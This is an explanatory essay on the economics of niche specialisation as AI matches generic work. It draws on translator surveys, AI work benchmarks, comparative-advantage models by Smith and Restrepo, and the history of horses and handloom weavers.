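# Niche specialisation when AI can match generic work: can human workers and small firms keep an advantage?

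## The question and the distinctions it needs

Niche specialisation is a competitive strategy in which a worker or small firm leaves the standard product to others and serves a limited group of buyers who want something that product lacks. The strategy has drawn new attention because AI systems now produce much ordinary text, code, design and analysis at the level of paid professionals, for a small fraction of the price. Whether people can still earn a living by selling something other than the output itself depends on economics as much as on technology, and the answer varies heavily with how "earn a living" and "AI can do it" are defined.

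A commercial translator in Montreal has spent twenty years translating product manuals, staff handbooks and company newsletters from English into French. Her clients can now get usable translations of these from an AI model in seconds, for almost nothing. She might still undercut the model on jobs so small or awkward that nobody has set up AI for them. She might do better work than the model, or know something rare, such as the vocabulary of aircraft maintenance. She might sign the translation and answer for its mistakes. Or a client might simply want a person to do it.

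Many real translators are in her position. For *Quebec Translators in the Age of AI*, Bowker and Rodrigues (2026) surveyed members of Quebec's professional association in November and December 2025. Many reported lost work, clients who insisted on AI tools, and a shift towards post-editing, which means correcting a machine's draft instead of translating from scratch. Of the 197 who answered a question about leaving the profession because of AI, 29.4% said they were thinking of it and another 17.8% were undecided. Pay for post-editing can also fall. One translator told CIOL, Britain's Chartered Institute of Linguists, that the agency that supplied most of their work had already halved its post-editing rates and now wanted to cut them further. The Quebec sample is small (175 people finished the questionnaire) and consists mostly of experienced translators, about half of them freelance, so it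 is better evidence of how established professionals see their prospects than of how much work has been lost.

### Generic output, niches and durable advantage

Generic output is work that a buyer would accept from any competent producer, because they care only about the result. This has little to do with difficulty. A company's tax return takes years of training to prepare, yet most companies would take a correct one from anybody. A wedding speech is easy to write, but hardly any couple would accept one from a stranger. Sellers of generic output can compete on little except price. *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (SmarterArticles, 2026) describes research that found something like this on the freelance platform Upwork. In the jobs most exposed to AI, the posted hourly rate became a better predictor of who got hired after ChatGPT appeared, and signs of skill became worse predictors.

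A niche is a limited part of a market whose buyers want something the standard product does not give them. In translation, for example, an airline may need its maintenance manuals in exact technical French, and a novelist may want to debate a line of dialogue with her translator.

Besides a niche, the translator needs a durable advantage, which is a reason for buyers to choose her that persists after AI improves and rivals respond. Translators often hear that they should specialise in fields where AI models have had little text to learn from. This may well be sound advice for the next few years, but the advantage lasts only until a model learns the field or enough other translators follow the same advice.

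### What AI can match, and who uses it

The Remote Labor Index comes closest to measuring what a freelancer's client could get from AI. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes the method. Testers give an AI agent the client's brief and files from real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video, graphic design and data analysis. Human evaluators then compare the agent's work with what a paid professional delivered. The score is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good. When the index came out, the best agent scored 2.5%. Less than eight months later, Claude Fable 5 scored 15.8% on a budget of $150 per project. The current figure, from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, is 41.3%.

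*The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) points out that this figure is not a share of jobs, because the index samples selected remote projects and leaves out much of what employment involves. The Center for AI Safety found that models were no less successful on projects that take a professional longer. They finished digital art and code that would take a person hours, but failed at transcribing music, which a skilled person does quickly. Choosing a specialism with longer or more laborious jobs is therefore no protection in itself.

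AI models score higher on other tests of office work, but the results still give reason for caution about finished jobs. On Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*, the best agent scores 75.5% on multi-hour tasks from investment banking, corporate law and consulting. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models averaged 65% on the regular tasks of staff at the research group Epoch AI, such as graphic design and planning research projects. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six newer models met the standard Epoch sets for an employee. Work that is two-thirds right is valuable to a client, but somebody has to find and fix the other third. That is the job of a post-editor, and the rates quoted to CIOL suggest that being needed for it does not guarantee good pay.

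The translator loses no work to a model that could replace her until a client uses it. Census Bureau survey figures cited in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) show that 25.0% of American business establishments now use AI and 28.2% expect to use it within six months. Growth has slowed among businesses with fewer than ten employees. In the same survey, the share of businesses using AI had been between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to May 2026, according to *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (U.S. Census Bureau, 2026).

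Estimates of AI use depend heavily on whether they count firms, employees or individuals. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, reports that 18% of firms used AI in the winter of 2025–26, but 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees, because large firms adopt sooner. The share is higher still among individuals. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, cites a survey in which about 41% of them used generative AI for work in November 2025. For the translator, these averages matter less than her own client list. More than 60% of software companies and publishers already use AI, while most small local businesses probably do not. These surveys also count any use in any business function, so a client that uses AI may be far from handing over all its translation.

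### Three tests of survival

People who say that human work will survive AI may be making a claim about any of three things. The first is whether a person can earn a living wage from that work, meaning enough to cover ordinary needs without other support. The second is how many people can do so. The third is the labour share, the fraction of national income paid for work rather than to owners of capital such as machines, buildings and computing equipment.

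An invented economy of 100 workers shows how far these can diverge. Suppose a living wage is $40,000 a year and prices never change. Before AI, every worker earns $60,000 and the owners of capital receive $4 million. The other rows show three possible outcomes after AI arrives.

| | Yearly pay | Workers earning a living wage | Total wages | Total income | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 workers at $60,000 | 100 | $6 million | $10 million | 60% |
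| A few good niches | 10 at $120,000, 90 at $20,000 | 10 | $3 million | $20 million | 15% |
| Rich owners, steady wages | 100 at $60,000 | 100 | $6 million | $40 million | 15% |
| A few stars | 10 at $420,000, 90 at $20,000 | 10 | $6 million | $10 million | 60% |

Somebody earns a living wage in every row, so a profile of one thriving bookbinder or consultant is consistent with all of them. The labour share is also a poor guide to how many people get by. It is 15% both when ninety workers are in poverty and when nobody is, and it stays at 60% even when ten stars take most of the wages.

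*AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025), a review of models and evidence, begins with the standard production function of older growth theory, Y = A·K^α·L^(1−α), where Y is output, A technology, K capital and L labour. In that formula labour always receives the fraction 1−α of income, however good the technology becomes, so total wages rise in step with output. Economists found this too restrictive once labour's share of income began to fall in rich countries in the 1980s. The function that replaced it lets the ease of substituting machines for workers vary. If substitution is easy and machines get cheaper, firms shift so much spending to machines that labour's share falls, though wages in dollars may rise or fall.

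Pay and the number of jobs can also move in opposite directions within a single trade. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues explain that when a technology takes over the tasks that need the least expertise, the remaining specialists can earn more. When it lets more people do expert work, employment in the trade may grow while wages fall. Post-editing could go the second way if a good machine draft lets a bilingual person with little training do work that once required a certified translator, in which case more people would do the work but fewer would earn a living from it.

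### When everyone specialises

Inferring "they can all do it" from "she can do it" is the fallacy of composition, which assumes that what is true of one member of a group must be true of the whole group. One person at a concert sees better by standing up, but hardly anyone sees better if everyone stands.

Suppose clients spend $1.6 million a year on French translations of medical device documents, and twenty specialists share the work equally, earning $80,000 each. If one generalist retrains and joins them, the average falls to about $76,000, and she still does very well. If eighty generalists do the same, a hundred people share the same $1.6 million and earn $16,000 each. For all of them to earn the $40,000 living wage, clients would have to spend two and a half times as much.

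Manufacturers might spend more, since lower rates could lead them to translate documents that they used to leave in English. The eighty might also spread across many specialisms instead of crowding into one. This is the best reply to the objection, because the advice to "find a niche" does not send everybody to the same place. How well the reply works depends on how many niches there are, how much their buyers spend, and how hard they are to enter. Any barrier that protects the twenty specialists also keeps the eighty out.

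Translators in Quebec show early signs of crowding into niches. Bowker and Rodrigues found that specialisation and further training were the most common strategies among translators trying to sustain their careers, though over half of the respondents still had general translation in their profile. They point to entertainment, arts and culture as a field that is growing in Europe and in which fewer than 30% of their respondents specialise. One translator could reasonably move into that field, but it would need far more work to support all of the association's roughly 2,750 members. Canada's federal Translation Bureau, the main employer of the country's translators, has also announced that it will cut its workforce by a quarter by 2030, which may put more experienced people in search of the same work. Generic translation is becoming a weaker fallback, as del Rio-Chanona and colleagues cite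 falls of 20–50% in online demand for skills that AI can easily replace, such as writing and translation.

### Two premises about AI's reach

Much disagreement about niches comes from different assumptions about what AI can do. Under the ordinary-work premise, AI matches only ordinary work, and people remain better at work that is unusual, difficult or dependent on knowledge missing from the training data. Under the all-work premise, AI can deliver any result that a person can. The evidence of late 2026 fits the ordinary-work premise, since the best models still fall short on more than half of the Remote Labor Index and perform below an employee's standard at Epoch. But the leading score on that index was 2.5% about a year ago, so an argument that relies on the ordinary-work premise may be correct today but not for long.

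Two of the translator's options are to do better work than the model and to specialise in a field where the model lacks knowledge. Neither is possible under the all-work premise, because the model could then match her work in any field.

Her hope of being cheaper on small or awkward jobs can survive a model that can do everything, provided that fitting the model to each job costs more than hiring her. It ends when the model can do its own fitting at negligible cost. The argument from comparative advantage, which says that a producer who is worse at everything can still have work to do, also holds when the model can do everything, as long as the model's capacity is scarce. That argument doesn't establish what her work would pay.

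Accountability depends more on law and insurance than on ability. A client may want a human translator to sign the translation even if a model would make fewer mistakes. But if an AI company agrees to pay for errors, the client may stop caring about a human signature while the model is still the weaker translator.

A buyer's wish for human work is the advantage least exposed to progress in AI, because no improvement turns a machine's translation into a person's. A Financial Times columnist, writing in The Irish Times, discusses an essay in which the economist Alex Imas argues that even if AI could make most goods and services more cheaply than people can, buyers would use their growing wealth to buy more things valued partly because a person made them. The columnist finds the idea plausible but raises a problem of distribution. If the gains from automation go to a small group at the top,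 large numbers of people could end up competing to please that group. A carpenter with the right customers would then do well, but the demand for human work, though real, would not be nearly enough to give most people a living.

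## Comparative advantage: work for the less able producer

Comparative advantage still applies if AI becomes better than people at everything, because chips that are busy with one job cannot do another. Economists have applied the same reasoning to trade between countries for two centuries.

### Ricardo's principle

The English economist David Ricardo set out the principle of comparative advantage in 1817. Econlib, an economics website, explains it with the example of a weaving household in Lancashire at about that time. The master weaver is faster than his apprentice at everything, including winding yarn onto bobbins. The apprentice still does all the winding, because the household loses an hour's worth of the master's cloth when the master winds for an hour, but little cloth when the apprentice does.

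The master has an absolute advantage in both tasks because he gets more done in the same time. The apprentice has a comparative advantage in winding because his opportunity cost (the cloth he gives up to wind each bobbin) is lower. Any two producers have different opportunity costs unless one is better by exactly the same factor at everything. If the master were twice as fast at both weaving and winding, it would not matter who did the winding.

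### Noah Smith's argument

In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024), the economics blogger Noah Smith applied the principle to AI. His argument runs as follows:

1. AI becomes better than people at every task.
2. AI needs compute for everything it does, and at any given time the world has a limited amount.
3. Compute that goes to one task is unavailable for others, so the real cost of using AI for a task is the value of the best other thing the compute could have done.
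4. People work without compute, so employing them takes no AI away from anything.
5. It therefore pays to leave some tasks to people, even though AI would do them better.

Smith calls the limit on compute a producer-specific constraint, meaning that it restricts AI but not people. Suppose a certain amount of compute can produce $1,000 of value as a doctor in a one-hour appointment, while a human doctor can produce $200. If the same compute could produce $2,000 as an electrical engineer, using it for the appointment wastes $1,000. The human doctor should therefore see the patient, even though the AI would produce five times as much value in the appointment.

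She might also be well paid. Smith writes that rich people in a country with an income of $10 million per person would readily pay $2,000 for a doctor's appointment. He presents all this as possible, and perhaps likely, but not guaranteed. When he reposted the essay in 2026, he complained that most readers had taken it as a promise.

The example assumes that the AI's engineering work stays worth $2,000. Engineering firms will use compute for their most valuable projects first, so as compute grows, the next project is worth less. Once it is worth under $800, the AI should see the patient, because its $1,000 of doctoring is then worth more than the human's $200 of doctoring plus the engineering. Smith replies that more AI makes society richer and a richer society wants more of what AI does best, so the opportunity cost of using AI for anything else keeps rising "without limit". Wages depend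 heavily on whether he is right.

### What the less able producer can charge

Suppose an hour of compute can produce 100 market reports or 10 care plans for elderly patients, and an hour of human work can produce one report or one care plan. Each care plan takes the place of ten reports if AI writes it, but only one if a person does. The person should therefore write care plans, and each one she finishes frees a tenth of an hour of compute, enough for ten more reports.

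However, her pay is limited. A clinic that cares only about the result can get a care plan from AI for a tenth of the rent for an hour of compute, so it will not pay her more than that. She writes one plan an hour, so she can earn at most a tenth of that rent per hour. The table shows what happens to her if the compute rent falls from $50 to $1 while the price of a room, which depends on scarce land, stays at $20 a night.

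| Rent of a compute-hour | Most she can earn per hour | Price of a report | Reports an hour's pay buys | Hours of work for a night's room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | $5.00 | $0.50 | 10 | 4 |
| $1 | $0.10 | $0.01 | 10 | 200 |

Her comparative advantage is the same in both rows. Her pay still buys as many reports as before, ten times as many as she could write herself. But it buys only a fiftieth as much of anything whose price is set by scarce land or energy, and at $1 she cannot afford housing.

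Better software has the same effect as cheaper compute. If a compute-hour produced fifty times as many reports and care plans, her ceiling would drop to 10 cents even if the rent stayed at $50. For the ceiling to stay at $5, the rent would also have to rise fifty-fold. Smith's reply about opportunity cost therefore holds only if the rent on compute grows at least as fast as AI's productivity at the work people do.

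### Restrepo's model

Yale economist Pascual Restrepo (2025) works out what happens to wages under two assumptions in *We Won't be Missed*, a working paper for the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER). He assumes that some finite amount of compute can replace a person in every kind of work, and that the stock of compute is finite at any moment but grows without bound. The latest text dates from October 2025, and the NBER lists it as forthcoming in the volume *The Economics of Transformative AI*.

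The model starts from a simple equation for each kind of work ω:

X(ω) = L(ω) + Q(ω)/α(ω)

X is the amount of that work done, L is the human time spent on it, Q is the compute used for it, and α is the compute needed to replace one unit of human time. In the example above, α is 0.1 compute-hours for care plans and 0.01 for reports.

Restrepo then divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work is work the economy cannot keep growing without. If the amount of it does not grow without limit, its value will. He suggests food, shelter, energy, logistics and science as examples. Supplementary work can stay at a fixed amount, at a bounded price, while everything else grows. He says this may include arts and crafts, hospitality, design, customer support and the work of academic economists.

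Restrepo finds that AI eventually does every kind of bottleneck work, though people may do some of it too. This is consistent with Ricardo's principle, even though the human in the example no longer has the care plans to herself. Restrepo points out that Ricardo's own example of two countries and two goods requires only one of the countries to specialise. A large enough country makes both goods and sets their relative price, and AI is the large country here. If care plans are a bottleneck and only people write them, growth in compute increases the number of reports but not the number of care plans. Care plans then become so valuable that owners of compute start producing them as well.

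Once AI produces care plans alongside people, an hour of a person's work is worth exactly the compute it saves. Restrepo writes the long-run wage for a skill s as

W(s) = A × CEU(s)

where A is the price of a unit of compute, measured in goods, and CEU(s), the "compute-equivalent units" of the skill, is the compute needed to replace a person at the most compute-hungry task that skill covers. For the writer of care plans, CEU is 0.1 compute-hours, so the $5 ceiling becomes her actual wage. People in supplementary work that AI leaves alone earn less than the compute that would replace them. If they earned more, it would pay to automate their jobs. They are secure from automation because they are cheap, which is a poor sort of niche.

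Meanwhile, labour's share of income tends to zero. If the combined work of 100 people is worth 10 compute-hours every hour, labour gets half of all income when machines supply another 10 compute-hours in that time, but 1% when they supply 990. As in the earlier case of rich owners and steady wages, nobody's wage has fallen.

Restrepo's model supports half of Smith's reply about abundance. When compute is the limiting factor, the value of each extra unit falls as the stock grows, but levels off above zero. Comparative advantage therefore always matters, but in the basic model the opportunity cost of compute does not rise without limit. It can rise without limit in an extension where AI also does scientific research, because better technology makes every unit of compute more productive. The output formula then implies that wages rise with technology too, though output rises faster and the labour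 share still tends to zero.

### How scarce compute is

By one measure, compute is scarce compared with human brainpower. Restrepo cites estimates that all the world's computers together can perform about 10²¹ operations a second and that a human brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸. The computers would then be equivalent to between 1,000 and 100,000 brains, in a world of eight billion people. The estimate for computers dates from 2023, and the stock has grown since, but not by enough to close the gap.

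Data on what firms pay for AI suggest the opposite. *Payrolls to Prompts* (2026) reports that the businesses most exposed to AI replaced each dollar of labour with three cents of AI spending. If the AI did all the work that the dollar used to buy, a freelancer would have to cut her rates by 97% to compete on price. Evidently, AI can do a good deal of paid work without a whole brain's worth of computation. The tasks that firms have handed to AI are probably ones in which its cost advantage is unusually large, since firms have good reason to automate those first. They are more like the reports in the example than the care plans. *Payrolls to Prompts* also warns that substitution inside firms does not show that total demand for labour is falling.

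The cost of running a system at the level of GPT-3.5 (the model behind the first ChatGPT) fell 280-fold between 2022 and 2024, according to Stanford's AI Index, which Econlib cites. A fall of that size would lower the $5 ceiling to less than two cents. Econlib expects progress to slow, because shrinking transistors from their current size to the width of a single carbon atom would increase density only about 140-fold.

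Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, a response to Restrepo's paper, also doubt that compute can keep growing as it has. The performance of ordinary processors improved by 52% a year from 1994 to 2003, but by only 4% a year from 2015 to 2018. Graphics chips, which run most AI, have held up longer but face the same physical limits. This is less reassuring for workers than it sounds, because better algorithms also lower the wage ceiling by letting the same chips do more work. They report that between 2014 and 2023 better algorithms improved language models as much as a 22,000-fold increase in compute would have, while more efficient hardware gave a 45-fold gain.

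Which limit applies also affects how suddenly wages change. If AI can do a job but compute is too scarce to spare, Restrepo finds that automation arrives gradually and total wages rise throughout, although people with a particular skill may lose income for a time. If compute is plentiful and the only obstacle is that AI cannot yet do the job, pay can drop suddenly when AI becomes able to do it, because workers lose the scarcity premium on the last task that only their group could do. Smith acknowledges a similar result in a model by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, where wages fall abruptly at the end, though not to zero.

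Translation looks much more like the sudden case. The Montreal translator's clients did not wait years for compute to become cheap enough for staff handbooks. Smith's argument would help her only if so many better uses for compute appeared that it became too expensive for clients to use on handbooks.

### Resources that people and AI both need

There is a good argument that workers as a group cannot lose from AI as long as they can still produce what they used to without it. Restrepo imagines a small cross-section of the workforce moving to a zone without AI and carrying on as before. Their output would be the same, so they could earn at least their old wages. If markets are competitive, workers outside the zone must together earn at least as much, because otherwise it would be profitable to set up the zone. The writer of care plans is in this position because she can still write a report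 for herself, however much it costs to rent compute.

The argument works only if compute and human skill are the only scarce resources. People in the zone also need land, power and materials, and they would have to outbid data centres for them. Restrepo accepts this, but adds that AI would help to expand the supply of land and energy, and that wages and land rents combined would rise even if it did not. He notes that people own land just as they own their labour. But many people own no land, and tenants gain nothing when land rents rise.

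Thompson and colleagues also object that Restrepo measures gains relative to an economy with no automation. Today's workers already live with some automation, and moving from partial to full automation could leave them worse off. Thompson and colleagues point out that wages have fallen in the past when machines took over the most expert part of a job.

Smith included the caveat about shared resources in his original essay. People need energy, though not compute, and AI could become so valuable that its owners bid the price of energy beyond what people can pay for fuel or even food. This has happened on a smaller scale with other resources. Farming businesses use most of the water in the Colorado River, which sometimes leaves nearby households short. Historians think that growing crops for sale worsened a famine that killed millions in India in the late 1800s.

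He doubted that it would come to this, partly because of Rock's Law, the observation that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years. Energy prices have not risen that fast, he reasoned, so something other than energy must be limiting the supply of chips, and people do not compete for it. But each new generation of factories has also produced far more computing power, so a rise in the price of a factory need not raise the price of computation. The 280-fold fall in the cost of running AI happened while Rock's Law was supposedly in force.

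In *Conversation with Noah Smith*, an exchange of emails from March 2024, the blogger Steve Newman accepted that compute may be limited this year, but asked why anyone who cared only about wealth would spend resources on keeping human workers alive when the same resources could build more chip factories. A farm robot could clear land for a factory, farmland could hold solar panels, and the materials in houses could go into robots. Newman also saw no reason why rising factory costs should stop the world from building more factories, of an older type if necessary. Smith agreed about the factories, but said that the larger question depended on technology and that his own argument needed some limit on turning energy into compute.

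By the end, Smith and Newman agreed on nearly everything. If nature limits the resources that can go into making AI, comparative advantage should leave plenty of work for people. If it does not, governments could create a limit by restricting data centres' energy use, or they could share the wealth, for example by nationalising natural resources and paying everyone a dividend. Without any of these, many people could become destitute, though Smith added that this would happen only if AI could replace the full range of human skills. Newman did not expect a significant natural limit.

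Smith's 2026 repost turns an argument that began as a reason not to worry about jobs into a case for laws that stop data centres from taking too much land and energy. Such laws would help workers by leaving more land and energy for people and by keeping compute scarce, which keeps the ceiling on wages high. But scarce compute also raises prices for buyers. In the example, keeping the rent at $50 keeps pay at $5 an hour, but it also keeps reports fifty times more expensive than they need to be.

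### The cost of hiring a person

The example so far leaves out the cost of finding the human worker, briefing her and checking her care plan. If that costs the clinic a dollar more per plan than using AI does, the most it will pay her is $4 when compute rents for $50. When compute rents for $1, an extra cost of ten cents, which is less than the clinic might spend on reading her email, reduces the most it will pay her to zero.

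A worker is worse off when her task sits in the middle of a longer job. *Chaining tasks, redefining work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models production as a sequence of steps, in which AI can carry out several neighbouring steps as an unbroken chain. A person in the middle breaks the chain and adds coordination work. The paper shows that a step may then not go to whoever has the comparative advantage in it. A clinic might let AI assess the patient, write the care plan and book the visits, even though a person has the comparative advantage in writing the care plan. A freelancer is better placed if she can take over a whole job and hand back a finished result.

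People can also be paid to coordinate. In the model in *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), people can earn more than an AI that far exceeds them in every field of work if they are sufficiently better at coordinating. As AI improves, human coordinators move from teams of people to teams of AIs and remain employed, while people whose strength is producing things drop out of work. Even the coordinators' wages fall along the path the paper plots. This case is also weaker than Smith's because it assumes that people keep an absolute advantage in coordination.

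### What happened to the horses

Critics of Smith on online forums mainly object that comparative advantage determines who should do which task but does not guarantee a wage high enough to live on, even if the wage is above zero. One forum essay, *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, works through a case in which comparative advantage holds but the worker still loses the job.

A horse can plough one acre a day or haul 5 ton-miles of freight (a ton-mile is one ton carried one mile). A tractor can plough 5 acres or haul 50 ton-miles. To plough an acre, the horse gives up 5 ton-miles of haulage and the tractor gives up 10, so the horse has the comparative advantage in ploughing. A farmer with three acres to plough can give one to the horse, which frees the tractor to haul 10 more ton-miles. But if hauling them earns less than the horse costs to keep, the farmer is better off without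 the horse.

Canals did not reduce the overall demand for horses, even though a horse on a towpath could pull fifty times as much as a horse with a cart. Railways ruined the stagecoaches, cutting the number of daily coaches between Liverpool and Manchester from 29 in early 1830 to one by 1833. But horses still had to carry goods and passengers to and from the stations, and the number of horses in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901. The internal combustion engine then replaced horses in almost every role, contrary to what centuries of evidence would have suggested in 1900. By 1960 the American horse population was 85% below its peak.

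The price of hay fell by half between 1910 and 1930, but cheaper goods did not save the horses. According to Smith, horses also needed urban land for stables and people's time for their care, and both had become more valuable in other uses. The writer of care plans at the lower rent is in the same position, because she can buy plenty of reports but cannot afford a room.

The economist Wassily Leontief made the comparison with people in 1966 and again in the early 1980s. Most economists stopped taking it seriously after unemployment fell, but it has returned with AI. Edwards (2026) describes a January paper in which two Goldman Sachs analysts asked how worried people should be, and sums up their answer as "Quite, but not too much".

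Unlike horses, people can own shares in AI companies and vote for governments that tax those companies. Smith thinks most governments would step in long before anyone starved. This is a good reason to expect people to be fed, but it has no bearing on whether their work will pay, and someone who lives on dividends or a public allowance has not kept an advantage in the market.

In *You are not a horse* (2026), the economist Brian Albrecht argues that human workers can move into other work in a way that horses could not. Demand for human labour would fall to zero only if no spending paid for human work at any point in the supply chain. A cup of coffee contains the work of the barista, the roaster, the farmer, the trucker and the people who built the truck. Machines would have to replace all of them, and their equivalents in every other product. When AI makes one thing cheaper, people spend what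 they save on something else, which would also have to contain no human work.

So far, he argues, the savings from automation have tended to go to workers. American industries that buy the most software pay 67% of the value they add to employees, compared with 55% in those that buy the least. This counts against the view that automation must displace workers, but software has needed people to operate it, and an AI that can do any job would not need them.

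Demand for labour can also collapse without falling to zero. American farms still had about three million horses and mules in 1960, down from 27.3 million in 1920. Evidence that some demand for human labour will survive therefore does not show that people will avoid what happened to horses.

Albrecht calculates what he calls the lowest possible bound on labour's share of income. He assumes that AI takes over 85% of the economy entirely, and that the other 15% of spending goes to things like elder care, surgery and live performance, in which at least 30% of the price pays for human work. Labour would then receive at least 0.15 × 0.30, or 4.5%, of all income. This bound holds only if the 15% survives, which depends on how much people will want goods that include human work by definition.

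In the invented economy of 100 workers, total income was $10 million before AI. At that income, a labour share of 4.5% would give workers an average of $4,500 a year. Total income would have to grow almost ninefold, to about $89 million, for the average to reach the living wage of $40,000, and more than thirteenfold to restore the original $60,000. Smith has growth on that scale in mind when he imagines a society made fabulously rich by AI. At 10% growth a year, the average would take about 23 years to reach the living wage. Even then, a surgeon and a concert pianist could take most of the labour income, as in the earlier case of a few stars.

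## Competing on cost: handloom weavers and markets too small to automate

A person who is slower or less accurate than a machine can still keep the work by being cheaper. She can accept less pay than the machine costs to run, though the price of renting compute then caps her earnings, as described above. Or she can serve a market too small for anyone to recover the cost of automating it. Britain's handloom weavers did both, and about 40,000 people still wove cotton by hand in 1850, nearly fifty years after the first commercially successful power loom.

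### The weavers' good years

Making cotton cloth involves spinning raw cotton into yarn and then weaving the yarn on a loom. Machines took over spinning first. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, report that spinning 100 pounds of cotton took over 50,000 hours of work in the early 1700s and about 300 by 1795. Yarn became cheap, but no machine could yet weave it profitably, so demand for weavers rose sharply. Most weavers worked at home with yarn from a manufacturer, who paid them by the piece.

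Around 1770, handloom weavers earned about as much as building labourers, according to *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom* (Allen, 2016). In the best years, during the Napoleonic Wars, they earned two or three times as much as labourers, and one British man in ten was weaving cotton. According to *The Lancashire Cotton Industry* (Chapman, 1904), some muslin weavers delivered their cloth in top boots and ruffled shirts, and objected when other tradesmen came into their rooms at the pub.

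The good years were patchier than weavers later remembered. Chapman notes that makers of fustian, a coarse cloth, were already in distress by the early 1790s. Murray (1976) points out in *A Social History of the Scottish Handloom Weavers, 1790-1850* that weavers seeking help from Parliament in the 1830s had reason to exaggerate how well they had once lived. Among Scottish weavers of book muslin, a fine cloth, weekly pay fell by 44% between 1790 and 1807, while the price of oatmeal rose by 47%.

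### More weavers, less pay

In 1910 the statistician G. H. Wood compiled the fullest series on employment and pay, which Acemoglu and Johnson use. The table shows it alongside contemporary counts of power looms. Pay is in shillings (twenty to the pound) and pence (twelve to the shilling), and the loom count in the 1830 row dates from 1829.

| Year | Handloom weavers in cotton | Power looms | Weekly pay of a handloom weaver |
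|---|---|---|---|
| 1788 | 108,000 | – | – |
| 1806 | 184,000 | few | 20s |
| 1813 | 212,000 | 2,400 | – |
| 1820 | 240,000 | 14,150 | 8s 3d |
| 1830 | 240,000 | 55,500 | 6s 3d |
| 1833 | 213,000 | 100,000 | – |
| 1839 | 135,000 | – | – |
| 1850 | 40,000 | – | – |
| 1862 | 3,000 | – | – |

Estimates of the number of weavers are rough. According to Cunningham's *The Industrial Revolution*, a government investigator in about 1840 was widely told that there were almost as many cotton handlooms as ever, whereas Wood's series had fallen by more than two-fifths by then. But nobody seriously disputes the fall in pay. According to the Open University's *'Alas Poor Weavers'*, weavers in east Lancashire could earn up to 23 shillings a week at the start of the century, but were earning between 5 and 8 by 1826, the year of an uprising there.

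Between 1806 and 1820, the number of weavers rose by 30% and their pay fell by 59%, so their combined earnings fell by nearly half. The trade still employed so many people in 1830 that a count of jobs alone would have made it look very healthy. The weavers are good evidence that work can persist for decades after it stops paying a decent living.

Chapman's figures show that, for a large part of the trade, a handloom weaver's weekly pay bought 281 pounds of plain food around 1800 and 83 pounds in the early 1830s. After rent and loom repairs, a family of six near Colne, in Lancashire, had about 47 shillings a week left for food and clothing in 1814 and less than 8 in 1833. Weavers also worked much longer for the money. Acemoglu and Johnson cite reports that they worked four days a week in the good years and six days a week, 14 to 16 hours a day, by the 1830s. Some of this evidence comes from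 inquiries that the weavers had petitioned for, but witnesses with no sympathy for them gave similar accounts.

Most of the fall in handloom weavers' pay came too early for the power loom to have caused it. In 1820 there were still seventeen handloom weavers for every power loom. At Bolton, the price for weaving one kind of cloth fell from 29 shillings in 1797 to 5 shillings and 6 pence in 1834, even though power looms were of little use for the town's goods.

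Crowding explains the early fall in pay better. Many people took up weaving because they could learn it easily, practise it at home and start with little money, according to Acemoglu and Johnson, who draw on Duncan Bythell's history *The Handloom Weavers* (2008, first published in 1969). After 1815, Murray adds, demobilised soldiers and sailors joined them, and people complained about the number of Irish immigrants in the trade. The result resembles the earlier example of eighty translators who all retrain for medical devices, except that the weavers also faced a new machine, the power loom, which probably prevented their pay from recovering after 1820.

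Many weavers stayed because they had few alternatives. Factories did not hire on a large scale until the 1820s, and the first power-loom weavers were nearly all women, assisted by children. Some men disliked factory discipline and preferred to choose their own hours, even for lower pay. Others were too poor to change. Chapman describes cotton weavers who could have moved into linen but could not spare a few days to learn the work, or the 20 shillings it cost to refit a loom.

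Working for less did not always make handloom weavers the better choice for employers. An 1840 report quoted by Cunningham describes power-woven cloth as somewhat more expensive to make, once the cost of machinery was included, but says that a factory could promise a delivery date. An employer of cottage weavers could not tell within two or three weeks when all his cloth would come back. Poverty made this worse, because hungry weavers sold or pawned the yarn. Machine-made cloth was also more even, and in an account from the early 1820s in the Modern History Sourcebook, employers of hand weavers admit that their workers could not equal it. According to Chapman, dishonest manufacturers stamped handmade cloth "power-loom" to help it sell.

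### How high pay helped to bring in the power loom

Allen argues that the handloom weavers' prosperity helped to end their trade. A power loom had to make cloth more cheaply than the weavers did, so the more the weavers earned, the less efficient the loom could be and still be profitable.

Edmund Cartwright patented a power loom in the 1780s and spent about £30,000 on it, but never made it profitable. William Horrocks succeeded with a loom he patented in 1803, although it wove only 35 picks a minute (a pick is one pass of the shuttle across the cloth), while a good handloom weaver averaged 65. Horrocks's loom could compete because factories ran longer hours and employed women, who earned less than handloom weavers. A new machine for preparing the yarn also let one weaver and an assistant run two looms.

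Allen calculates the return on a mill of 100 looms, which cost about £4,500 to build. At the prices of 1800 to 1814, the looms had to run at 38 picks a minute to earn 15% a year, close to the speed of Horrocks's design when it came into use. If handloom weavers had earned only a labourer's wage, a piece of their cloth would have cost 249 pence instead of 279. The power loom would then have needed about 64 picks a minute, a speed that Allen says it did not reach until 1822. Somebody would have had to fund nearly twenty more years of development without any sales. He concludes that without the years of high weavers' wages, the power loom might never have been invented.

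Linen weaving in Ulster supports part of this. Power looms for cotton needed only minor changes to weave linen, yet Ulster's manufacturers still relied on handlooms in the 1840s because a weaver cost them only about a shilling a day. Then the Famine reduced the number of workers, wages rose in the 1850s, and power looms spread. This is good evidence that cheap labour delays the adoption of a machine that already exists. High pay also helps explain how a slow power loom could make money, but it is a weaker explanation for the loom's invention, because Cartwright had finished his experiments before weavers' pay rose sharply in the late 1790s.

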